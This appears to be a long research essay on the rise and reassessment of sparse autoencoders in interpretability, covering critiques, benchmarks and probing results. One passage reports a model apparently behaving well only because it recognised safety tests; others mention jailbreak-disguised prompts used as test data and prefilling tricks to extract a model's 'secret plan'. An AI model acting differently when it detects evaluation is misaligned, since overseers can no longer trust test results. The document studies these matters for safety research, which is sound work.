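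A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of the time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post to give more of this context. Another reader added that Galileo had a real prospect of clearly answering questions that people could previously only speculate about.

Before Galileo used the telescope to discover anything, it had already beaten the naked eye at spotting distant ships, and anyone who doubted it could wait for the ships to arrive. This gave people at least some reason to trust it when it showed them moons they couldn't see any other way. SAEs had very little support of this kind in 2023. Researchers were using them to look for unknown concepts without having checked how well they detected known ones.

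The Google DeepMind team had anticipated something like Ngo's objection. They accept that basic science may produce rare and very large successes that their approach would miss. They disagree among themselves about how much of it to do, but think some fraction of the field should do it. They are sceptical of "ungrounded long-term bets", however, because researchers without milestones can't tell whether they are making progress. They think long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that people move faster when they get feedback at each one. They also think it is harder to identify great ideas than to persevere with them.

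So they suggest a compromise. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then have to look for a task that shows the finding is real. The task can be very simple, such as predicting that an intervention will have a particular effect, and researchers can choose it after the fact. If they can't find one, they may extend the period, but only once.

Their post also contains a good counterexample. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Researchers on one project connected with that team started by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They had nothing to test until they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. They could then test, for example, whether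 holding that direction at a high value makes the model harder to trick into misbehaving. The Google DeepMind team concede that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for tasks from the start. They attribute Lindsey's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, in which there is a lot left to find.

If this is an example of good exploration, then good exploration can take several times longer than two weeks. But this exploration still took only a month or two, while more than two years passed between the Conjecture post and the systematic comparisons of 2025.

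### How many people should take a long shot?

The discussion so far has been about whether anyone should have explored SAEs. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) considers how many people should work on each approach to a problem. Kitcher imagines scientists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use one of two methods, such as X-ray crystallography or building models by educated guesswork. Each method becomes more likely to succeed as more people use it, but each extra person adds less than the one before. The community therefore often does best when some people use the method that everyone agrees is less promising. If every scientist chose the method most likely to work, nobody would try the other one.

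Kitcher also argues that ambition can help by drawing some scientists away from the favourite approach, since those who join a neglected one share the credit with fewer people if it succeeds.

Both points support working on SAEs in 2022, when hardly anyone did, but they don't support having so many people working on them in 2024. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Ordinary work produces 1 unit of value per person. There is also a long shot, which has a 10% chance of being a sound idea. If it is sound, n researchers get it to work with probability n/(n + 10), so ten people have an even chance. Success is worth 400 units, which is four times what the whole field would otherwise produce. The expected total is then:

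$$V(n) = 0.1 \times 400 \times \frac{n}{n+10} + (100 - n)$$

| Researchers on the long shot | Expected value of the long shot | Value of ordinary work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 99 | 102.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 50 | 83.3 |

The best share is a tenth of the field, or ten people. The tenth person adds 1.05 units to the long shot and gives up 1 unit of ordinary work, while the eleventh would give up the same amount and add only 0.95. If half the field works on the long shot, the total is lower than if nobody had tried it. Even with ten people, the long shot fails 95% of the time.

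Half the field would be the best share only if success were worth 3,600 units, nine times as much. The case for such a large share therefore depends on how transformative people expected SAEs to be. In their March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues write that the community's large investment made the most sense given the hope that SAEs would transform everything else people want to do with interpretability. This now seemed less likely, so they speculated that the field was "over-invested". Nanda similarly told 80,000 Hours that SAEs had seemed worth a lot of effort in case they proved to be a game changer, but now seem a fairly useful tool that doesn't deserve the attention it once had.

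This judgement is about 2025 and doesn't by itself show that the field was over-invested earlier. In the example, the best number of people to work on the long shot is 30 if it has a 40% chance of being sound, and 10 if new evidence lowers that chance to 10%. The same person could be right to want 30 people at first and 10 later. Smith and colleagues also didn't estimate how many people were working on SAEs or how many should have been, so it is hard to say how large they think the excess was.

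There are some signs that the problem began before 2025. Ngo defended interpretability in August 2023 but conceded that people were probably overweighting it, judging by how many junior researchers had chosen it for their projects. Nanda thinks the field was too focused on SAEs even if the only goal was to discover unexpected things inside models, which is what SAEs do best. The Google DeepMind team expect that curiosity-driven basic science will generally attract more people than it should, because many researchers enjoy it most.

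The example leaves out learning, since everyone chooses once. In the model in Zollman's paper, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods. Each uses whichever currently looks better, then sees their own results and those of some colleagues. When everyone sees everyone's results, the group settles on a method quickly, but a few unlucky early results can turn all of them away from the better one. They then stop using it, so they never discover the mistake. Groups that share fewer results, or whose members are stubborn, take longer but more often end up with the better method. Groups that do both can stay divided for too long. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that sharing less helps mainly when the two methods are hard to tell apart.

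People usually use this model to warn against giving up on a method too early, and that warning would have applied to SAEs if one bad comparison in 2023 had persuaded everyone to abandon them. But a field can also converge too early on a method that looks good. In 2024, researchers who had seen the same two papers and the same demonstrations mostly moved toward SAEs, which left fewer people to test the alternatives.

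### Why the bets were not independent

If a hundred researchers each judge a long shot independently, some will overrate it and others will underrate it, and many of these errors will cancel out. Errors about SAEs were less likely to cancel out, because people relied on the same tools, learned from the same mentors and saw the same publicity.

Shared tools were mostly a good thing. An SAE is expensive to train but cheap to use, so a laboratory that releases one saves other researchers a great deal of money. Sharing also means that the fiftieth researcher may add more than the example suggests. But free SAEs are the easy choice for a student with little compute, even when they aren't the best one. They can also give many projects the same flaw. Google DeepMind trained its first public SAEs for a chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. When Smith and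 colleagues later trained on conversations, the SAEs got better at detecting harmful requests, though they still did worse than a linear probe.

Mentoring had a similar effect. The interpretability researcher agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. Nanda takes on about eight researchers every six months through MATS, a training programme in AI safety. Something like this was already happening before SAEs took off. Someone who had run ARENA, another training programme, explained in a comment on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that many participants drifted towards mechanistic interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. That is a sensible way for one student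 to choose a topic, but eight students with the same mentor haven't judged independently whether the topic is promising.

The most famous piece of publicity was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released briefly in 2024. Anthropic had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, including a request for a spaghetti recipe. Nanda loved it, but told 80,000 Hours that very few people asked whether a written instruction to the model could have done the same. Nanda thinks it probably could not quite have. One success also didn't show how often the method works, so the audience couldn't tell whether a Statue of Liberty Claude was possible.

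Nanda thinks this is a general problem with how research spreads. Researchers choose projects in which they expect to succeed, people outside the field hear mostly about the successes, and much of the news travels on Twitter, where almost nobody reads past the first post of a thread. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular account of these events, describes excitement after the early results and tens of millions of dollars going into the field. Laboratories also had reasons to be enthusiastic in public. In spring 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track.

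It would be unfair to attribute all of this to hype. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* criticized the field, but its author later became more optimistic, mainly because of SAEs, while still seeing big problems with them. If the results could sway a prominent critic, it was reasonable for a student to find them persuasive too. But when the same few results persuade everyone, any error in them misleads the whole field.

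In the example, suppose that the researchers on the long shot share its expected value equally, and that people join as long as their share is more than the 1 unit they could produce elsewhere. Each share is 40/(n + 10), so people stop joining at n = 30. The field then produces 100 units, the same as if nobody had tried the long shot. Kitcher rightly credits ambition with getting people onto neglected ideas, but it keeps attracting them after the idea is no longer neglected. Now suppose that an impressive demonstration leads everyone to think the idea has a 20% chance of being sound when the real chance is 10%. The share people expect doubles, so they keep joining until there are 70 of them, and the field produces only 65 units.

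The same forces can also push people away from SAEs. Nanda admits writing the March 2025 post slightly provocatively to help the field shift away from SAEs, and says people often misread it as a claim that SAEs are useless. Now agarriga meets people who say that SAEs don't work and that one should do something else. Although SAEs have never helped in agarriga's own research, agarriga considers this an overcorrection. The number of people working on SAEs may still be a poor guide to how promising they are, as it was in 2024.

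## The case for baselines and practical tests first

Critics were asking for baselines and practical tests before the two SAE papers of autumn 2023 appeared, so the demand doesn't depend on hindsight. They could point to other interpretability methods that had looked convincing and then failed simple checks. But the main critics also thought some people should keep exploring, so they partly agreed with the people developing SAEs.

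### What critics wanted in 2023

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023) that interpretability research was not very productive and might stay that way. The post appeared in February, eight months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. A database already listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, but Casper saw a large gap between this research and anything an engineer could use. Casper accepted that purely exploratory work is good and necessary, but asked readers whether the field should keep exploring concepts and techniques or focus more on benchmarks and applications.

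Later in the series, Casper used a neuron in an image classifier to explain what would count as good evidence. Suppose a researcher generates a picture that strongly activates the neuron and looks like a dog. That the neuron detects dogs is still only a hypothesis. If the neuron is also more active on photos of dogs than on other photos, the hypothesis has passed a weak test. If removing the neuron stops the classifier from recognising dogs, even in unusual photos, and leaves everything else unchanged, the researcher has done something useful with the interpretation.

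By this standard, Bricken and colleagues did fairly well with their Arabic latent, since switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. But Casper also wanted researchers to hold every method to the same standard. An engineer who needs a model to stop doing something will use whatever works best, so an interpretability method has to compete with both ordinary retraining and other interpretability methods. Few researchers tried to show that their methods could. Casper found only four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, and thought none of them evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling.

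Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a good reply in the comments on Casper's first post. He said there may be no useful tools yet because researchers are following a clear plan that depends on parts nobody has built. Casper didn't know of any such plan. Nanda suggested superposition as an example, because researchers have to deal with it before they can really understand how the parts of a language model work together.

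This is probably the best reason for developing SAEs without practical results. But Greenblatt also said that a clear plan should make it obvious when the research is off track, and the plan for SAEs didn't. Nobody had worked out how accurately an SAE must reconstruct activations before the next step becomes possible. Greenblatt suspected that many interpretability researchers were relying on a vague sense that this sort of work must help. Greenblatt thought that might still be a good bet, but it is hard to know whether such a bet is going well.

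### Pictures that looked right

Casper's worry about plausible interpretations had a well-known precedent. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular ways of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, working back from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises one should change.

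The maps barely changed with two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Two others passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Some methods gave a more confusing result, including one that multiplies the gradient by the brightness of the pixel. Suppose an image has four pixels of brightness (0, 0, 3, 5), and a model multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and adds up the results. The gradient is the list of weights, so the map is (0, 0, 3, −10). If the weights are replaced with random ones, say (−1, 3, −2, 1), the map becomes (0, 0, −6, 5). The signs have flipped, so the pixel that counted for the answer now counts against it, and the one that counted against it now counts for it. But both maps highlight the last two pixels, because the first two are black and always give zero, so someone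 who only looks at where the map is bright will see the object with either set of weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced maps very similar to those from some of the methods. Researchers had often chosen methods partly because the maps looked good, which led them to methods that mostly traced outlines.

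A list of texts that strongly activate a latent can mislead people in the same way. Bricken and colleagues ran a version of the same test when they trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights. Human judgement passed the test, but automated interpretability scores failed it.

Adebayo and colleagues present this kind of test as a check to run before using a method. It can rule a method out, but a method that passes may still be useless. Researchers have to try a method on a practical task to find out whether it helps.

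### Finding planted flaws

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a test of this kind. It is usually hard to tell whether an interpretation is right because nobody knows the correct answer, so they planted one. They took a classifier that sorts photos into 1,000 categories and retrained it with some wrong labels, which gave it twelve hidden flaws called trojans. There were three types:

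- **Patches:** a small smiley face anywhere in a photo makes the classifier answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- **Styles:** a photo redrawn in the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" every time.
- **Natural features:** a photo that happens to contain a fork becomes "cicada" 31% of the time.

They then measured whether interpretability methods could locate the triggers or help people identify them. They tested sixteen saliency methods on the easier task, which was to mark where a patch was in photos that already contained one. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, and only one did so consistently.

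Nine other methods had to generate pictures of the trigger without any examples of it. For each method, 100 people looked at its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people were right less than half the time on average, and no method worked for the styles.

Casper and colleagues didn't test any SAEs, and all their models were image classifiers, so their results are not evidence that SAEs fail. One result even supports the idea behind SAEs. Pictures of neurons inside the network were less helpful than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues think this is probably because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and because looking at many inner neurons turns up a lot of irrelevant features. SAEs are supposed to solve the first problem.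 Someone could have tested this by replacing the neurons with SAE latents and checking whether people found more of the triggers.

The benchmark also suggests where SAEs might struggle. An SAE learns from activations, and it is unlikely to have a latent for a trigger that never appears in the data that produced them. Casper and colleagues make the general point that methods that depend on a dataset can't reveal failures absent from it.

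They say it isn't clear how strongly failure on their benchmark should count against a method. The benchmark has only twelve trojans, and its multiple-choice format may affect the results. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong, so they may be much easier to find than real ones. Given this uncertainty, a team whose SAEs failed in 2023 could reasonably have carried on, but it would at least have known how its SAEs compared with nine other methods.

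### Ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Casper made ten predictions about what the company's next SAE paper would do. The Manifold prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them in full, and Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) compares them with the paper.

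| Prediction | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| A model run through its SAE loses abilities that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
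| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a flaw that wasn't in that data | 5% | No |
| Using the SAE to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand harmful changes to its latents | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary changes to the model, rather than ones that suit a known latent | 5% | No |

Everything that Casper thought likely happened, and nothing else did. Casper then gave the paper a score. For something with probability p, the paper gained 1 − p if it did it and lost p if it didn't:

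$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

Adding up the ten probabilities gives 3.74 expected successes, and subtracting that from the 3 that happened gives the same score of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed expectations, but this seems to me a small shortfall. If the seven harder items were independent, Casper's probabilities implied a one in three chance that none of them would happen. They probably weren't independent, since a team interested in one such comparison is likely to try others, which makes it even less surprising that none happened.

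Which ones succeeded is more informative than how many did. The three successes were things that people had already done with interpretability methods, and none of them requires an SAE to outperform another method. Casper had written that the other seven were closer to showing that SAEs could compete with other techniques in practice. The paper mostly left out these comparisons, rather than reporting that SAEs lost them.

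One commenter on *EIS XIII* asked whether steering should count as a practical task. Casper objected that the researchers had found a latent first and then demonstrated what it could do, instead of starting with a list of changes someone wanted and trying to make them. Casper also objected that they hadn't compared the result with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Casper thought a fair comparison was necessary but admitted it would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of compute to train before anyone can make the first change.

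Other readers defended Anthropic's priorities. One argued that it was important to learn how well the method works on larger models, since people could plausibly have expected either better or worse results. The same reader pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments, but not the one on larger models.

This is a good reason for Anthropic to do the scaling experiment first, but a weaker reason to leave out the comparisons. People outside the company could test small SAEs on public models, but they didn't have access to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so only Anthropic could find out whether its new SAEs were better than simple methods on that model. Some tests would have taken little extra work. For example, another commenter suggested taking the latents for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and checking whether changing them affects the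 model's score on existing sycophancy benchmarks.

Casper, one of the most persistent advocates of practical tests, didn't think SAE research was misguided, and listed several possible uses for SAEs. *EIS XIII* instead criticized Anthropic for repeatedly publishing attractive examples and promoting them as progress on safety. In October 2024, a prediction market gave a 63% chance that SAEs or something similar would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. Casper thought this was too low.

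The Manifold market was on whether at least eight of the ten accomplishments would happen by late May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to no. But three had already happened, so a yes required five of the seven that Casper considered unlikely. The person running the market also presumed that they hadn't happened and waited for objections.

### How good is good enough?

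Greenblatt made a more technical version of the demand in 2024. Sharkey, one of the researchers behind the Conjecture experiment, had published a research agenda that relied on SAEs. Greenblatt commented that the agenda seemed to assume SAEs work well at their stated purpose, an assumption Greenblatt would have bet against. Greenblatt wanted to see one of two things, the first of which was a downstream task that shows SAEs work well enough to build on.

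The alternative was a much harder test of the explanations themselves. Researchers would explain a tiny part of a realistic language model in terms a person can understand, using as much labour as they needed. The explanation would have to be accurate enough that, if they explained the whole model equally well, the result would perform like a model trained with at least 75% of the original compute.

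This is much stricter than the share of loss recovered, the measure that Bricken and colleagues used. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and setting one layer to zero raises it to 5. Suppose also that a model trained with a fraction f of the original compute has this loss:

$$L(f) = 3 \times f^{-0.05}$$

| Share of loss recovered | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 3.42 | 7% |
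| 95% | 3.10 | 52% |
| 98% | 3.04 | 77% |

The losses are invented, but the first two percentages are close to those Bricken and colleagues reported for their main SAE and their largest one. Large increases in compute reduce a language model's loss only slightly, so a reconstruction that looks nearly perfect can throw away half of what training achieved. Greenblatt's test is even harder to pass because it applies to the explanations people write rather than to the SAE's reconstruction.

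Sharkey replied that SAEs might not be the final answer, but were the best method available for the ambitious goal of fully understanding a model. Scientists often learn by pushing the best available method further, even when it is flawed. Sharkey also pointed out that the agenda itself called for better methods. It acknowledged that the only reasons to favor sparsity were that it seemed to work and a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features, and it supported research into that assumption.

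This is a reasonable defence of some people continuing to work on SAEs. But being the best method for a goal that nobody can reach yet doesn't make SAEs good enough for any particular use. They were also the best only by some measures, and nobody had shown that they were better than a linear probe at detecting a concept that people can label.

Greenblatt agreed that SAEs were a reasonable direction to explore and very likely improved on earlier methods in at least some cases. But Greenblatt worried that the field was massive and that many people in it thought it was much further along than it was.

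Greenblatt also gave highly ambitious bottom-up interpretability, which tries to explain a whole model by starting from its small parts, about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes humans obsolete. Greenblatt still thought the ambitious project was a decent bet. These odds cover any method and leave out more modest benefits along the way, so they aren't estimates of how likely SAEs were to be useful.

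### What Google DeepMind regretted

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in its work on SAEs in 2024. It thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success with practical tasks instead of looking for the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. This is why the team felt it had learned so little, either way, in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

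The team learned far more from predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For instance, it expected sparse SAE probes to work better than ordinary probes out of distribution, but its experiments mostly contradicted this. Measuring reconstruction error couldn't test the team's expectations in this way.

Google DeepMind gives a later example of a failed prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's usual safety tests fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represents being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The Google DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

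The team regrets how it measured progress, but doesn't say that trying SAEs was a mistake. It still considers them a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model, and would like to see more work on them if the goal is something like finding evidence that a model is scheming. It moved people to other work because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, and it doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without testing them on practical tasks.

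We should take this admission seriously, because researchers rarely say that they spent much of a year inefficiently. But it was made in hindsight, in a post that tries to persuade other researchers to choose practical tasks. We also can't check how much faster the work would have gone in 2024 if practical tests had come first.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post went further and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, so the claim isn't just hindsight. But Casper had criticised the same field in detail and was still optimistic about SAEs in October 2024. People could foresee that reconstruction metrics wouldn't settle whether SAEs were useful, but the results of practical tests were much harder to predict, which was a good reason to run them.

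### Practical tests can mislead too

A practical task is only a stand-in for what people want. If researchers optimise a method for the task, its score can rise without the method getting better at anything else. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do extremely well on a benchmark but miss every lie from a model that doesn't write such statements.

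Chance makes this worse. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of an SAE, and random error typically moves each measured accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will look almost 4 points better than it is. The team can correct this error by testing the winner on new data, but new data of the same kind won't reveal that the lie detector is responding to something other than lying.

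This is a good argument against working towards one benchmark for years, but a weak one against testing SAEs early. In 2023 nobody had optimised SAEs for any practical task, so a first comparison would have had less of this problem than almost any later one. Researchers did optimise SAEs for reconstruction and sparsity, which are also stand-ins. Feature absorption is the kind of result you would expect from Goodhart's law, since the SAE gets a better score by learning a less accurate description of the model.

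A test can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to optimisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results of the random-weights test depend on the task and the data. The researchers made images containing more than one object and trained different networks to recognise different objects in them. On these images, the maps from Guided Backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed in 2018, highlighted the object that mattered to each network and looked clearly different when the weights were random. Anyone who abandoned the method because of the earlier test might have done so too soon.

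The hardest problem is that safety researchers care most about future models, and the method that works best today may not be the best one for them. One of the best current ways to get a secret out of a model is to write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post expects this to work less well as models get smarter and learn to watch for it. A comparison on current models could therefore favour this trick over methods that look inside the model, even if people will need those methods later. The commenter proposes making the test harder by teaching a current model about the trick and seeing which methods still work.

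## What happened when SAEs were tested on known concepts

Between October 2024 and March 2025, four groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on concepts the researchers could already name, which no one had done in 2023. The SAEs mostly did worse. Later papers have narrowed the gap in steering, and people still disagree about whether a perfect SAE would have done better at detection.

### An encouraging post and a discouraging paper

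The largest test of SAE probes began as a two-week project that Nanda supervised. In late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels posted the results in "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They collected more than 60 datasets of texts, each labeled with the answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is spam. For each dataset, they trained a sparse SAE probe on activations from Google's model Gemma 2 9B and compared it with the best of five ordinary classifiers.

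They measured performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2. The probe scores the harmful request higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

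SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers deliberately flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more labels flipped they won on over 60%. This fitted the theory that a probe on a few latents picks up few accidental patterns. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

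The researchers did careful work for a two-week project. They picked the best of the five baselines by its score on the test data, which makes the baselines look stronger than they would in practice, where nobody could choose that way. SAE probes won 27% of comparisons, but that isn't much use unless you can tell beforehand which ones they will win. Their largest wins and largest losses both came when there was little training data.

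Kantamneni and colleagues expanded the post into a February 2025 paper that reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 113 datasets, some with hard tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The five baselines are logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, with ten settings tried for each. The SAE probes use SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents.

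The researchers also changed the question. They wanted to know how much someone who already has the baselines would gain from having SAE probes as well. They call this design a "quiver of arrows". If B is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, the gain on a dataset is

$$\text{gain} = \text{test}\big(\text{best of } B \cup S\big) - \text{test}\big(\text{best of } B\big)$$

where "best" means the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, which the researchers set aside from the training data for this purpose. The gain can be negative. Suppose logistic regression would score 0.92 on the test data and an SAE probe 0.90, but on a small validation set the SAE probe happens to come out ahead, by 0.93 to 0.91. Someone who has both will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02.

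| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
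| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test examples altered on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets in some of the difficult conditions, but choosing them didn't improve the results. The change under label noise is harder to interpret because the paper used an SAE with 16,000 latents for that comparison, while the post used one with a million. The paper's main experiments used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. That favours the baselines a little, since some concepts may have a cleaner latent in another layer.

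The failures on shifted data are the most informative. One task was to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. It detected the English phrase rather than the concept its description suggested. Kantamneni and Engels had already seen similar failures with other phrases, and attributed them to the mostly English text on which Google DeepMind had trained the SAEs. If they are right, better training data might fix the problem.

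Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They asked a language model to rank eight latents per dataset by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

The post's most exciting results had been about flaws in the datasets. In one dataset, the task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, and a single latent did so with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent responded mainly to punctuation, which worked because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. The paper reports that an ordinary probe reveals the same flaw. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was also most active on punctuation.

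The other example was a well-known collection of sentences with labels for whether they are grammatical. A latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and often seemed to be right. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. Logistic regression also found such errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This was a real advantage for the latent, but it was shown on only one dataset.

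### A stronger baseline for whole texts

All these probes use only the last token of a text. Anthropic researchers had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology task when the probes could use every token. They trained a classifier on the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, which looked promising. But Anthropic's baseline had treated ordinary activations in the same way, by taking the highest value of each of the model's dimensions. A single dimension usually means little by itself, so its maximum is not much help. A better baseline learns which tokens to look at:

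$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{\,q \cdot x_u}}$$

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The direction v detects the concept, and q determines how much each token counts. Training adjusts both, and the weights a_t add up to 1. When the researchers added this baseline to the toolkit, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% represents only six or seven of the 60 datasets, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the apparent advantage shrank once the researchers put comparable effort into the baseline. This complicates the case for testing early, because the first results of a competent two-week test were favourable, and it took more work to reverse them. A similar test in 2023 might well have encouraged people to work on SAEs.

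Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs were slightly better at probing with plenty of data, but the trend was small compared with the variation between designs and wasn't statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given sparsity improved a lot over the same period. If SAEs were a young method that was quickly catching up, probing should have improved more clearly too.

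### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published their test on detecting harmful requests. They made the test difficult by adding jailbreaks, pieces of text that trick a model into complying. A request still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by putting "How many words are in the following text?" before an alarming text. A probe that only detects alarming words will misclassify these requests.

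The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different sources and used different disguises. The training jailbreaks included role-playing scenarios and a string of characters found by an optimisation algorithm, while the out-of-distribution set used two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. The harmless disguises in the out-of-distribution set were requests to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

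Linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution, which means they misranked about one in a thousand pairs of positive and negative examples. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse out of distribution, where Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to have an advantage.

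They then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Unlike a sparse SAE probe, such a probe can use every latent, so it tests whether the reconstruction keeps the information at all. On familiar test data, using the reconstruction lowered performance by only 0.0018. Out of distribution, it lowered performance by 0.048, which means that the probe put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order instead of one in a thousand. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced this drop only to 0.039. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly on unfamiliar data, and average reconstruction error over ordinary text wouldn't have revealed this.

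The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped them clean. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although they think simpler methods like those of Kantamneni and colleagues would probably have worked.

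### Steering towards a named concept

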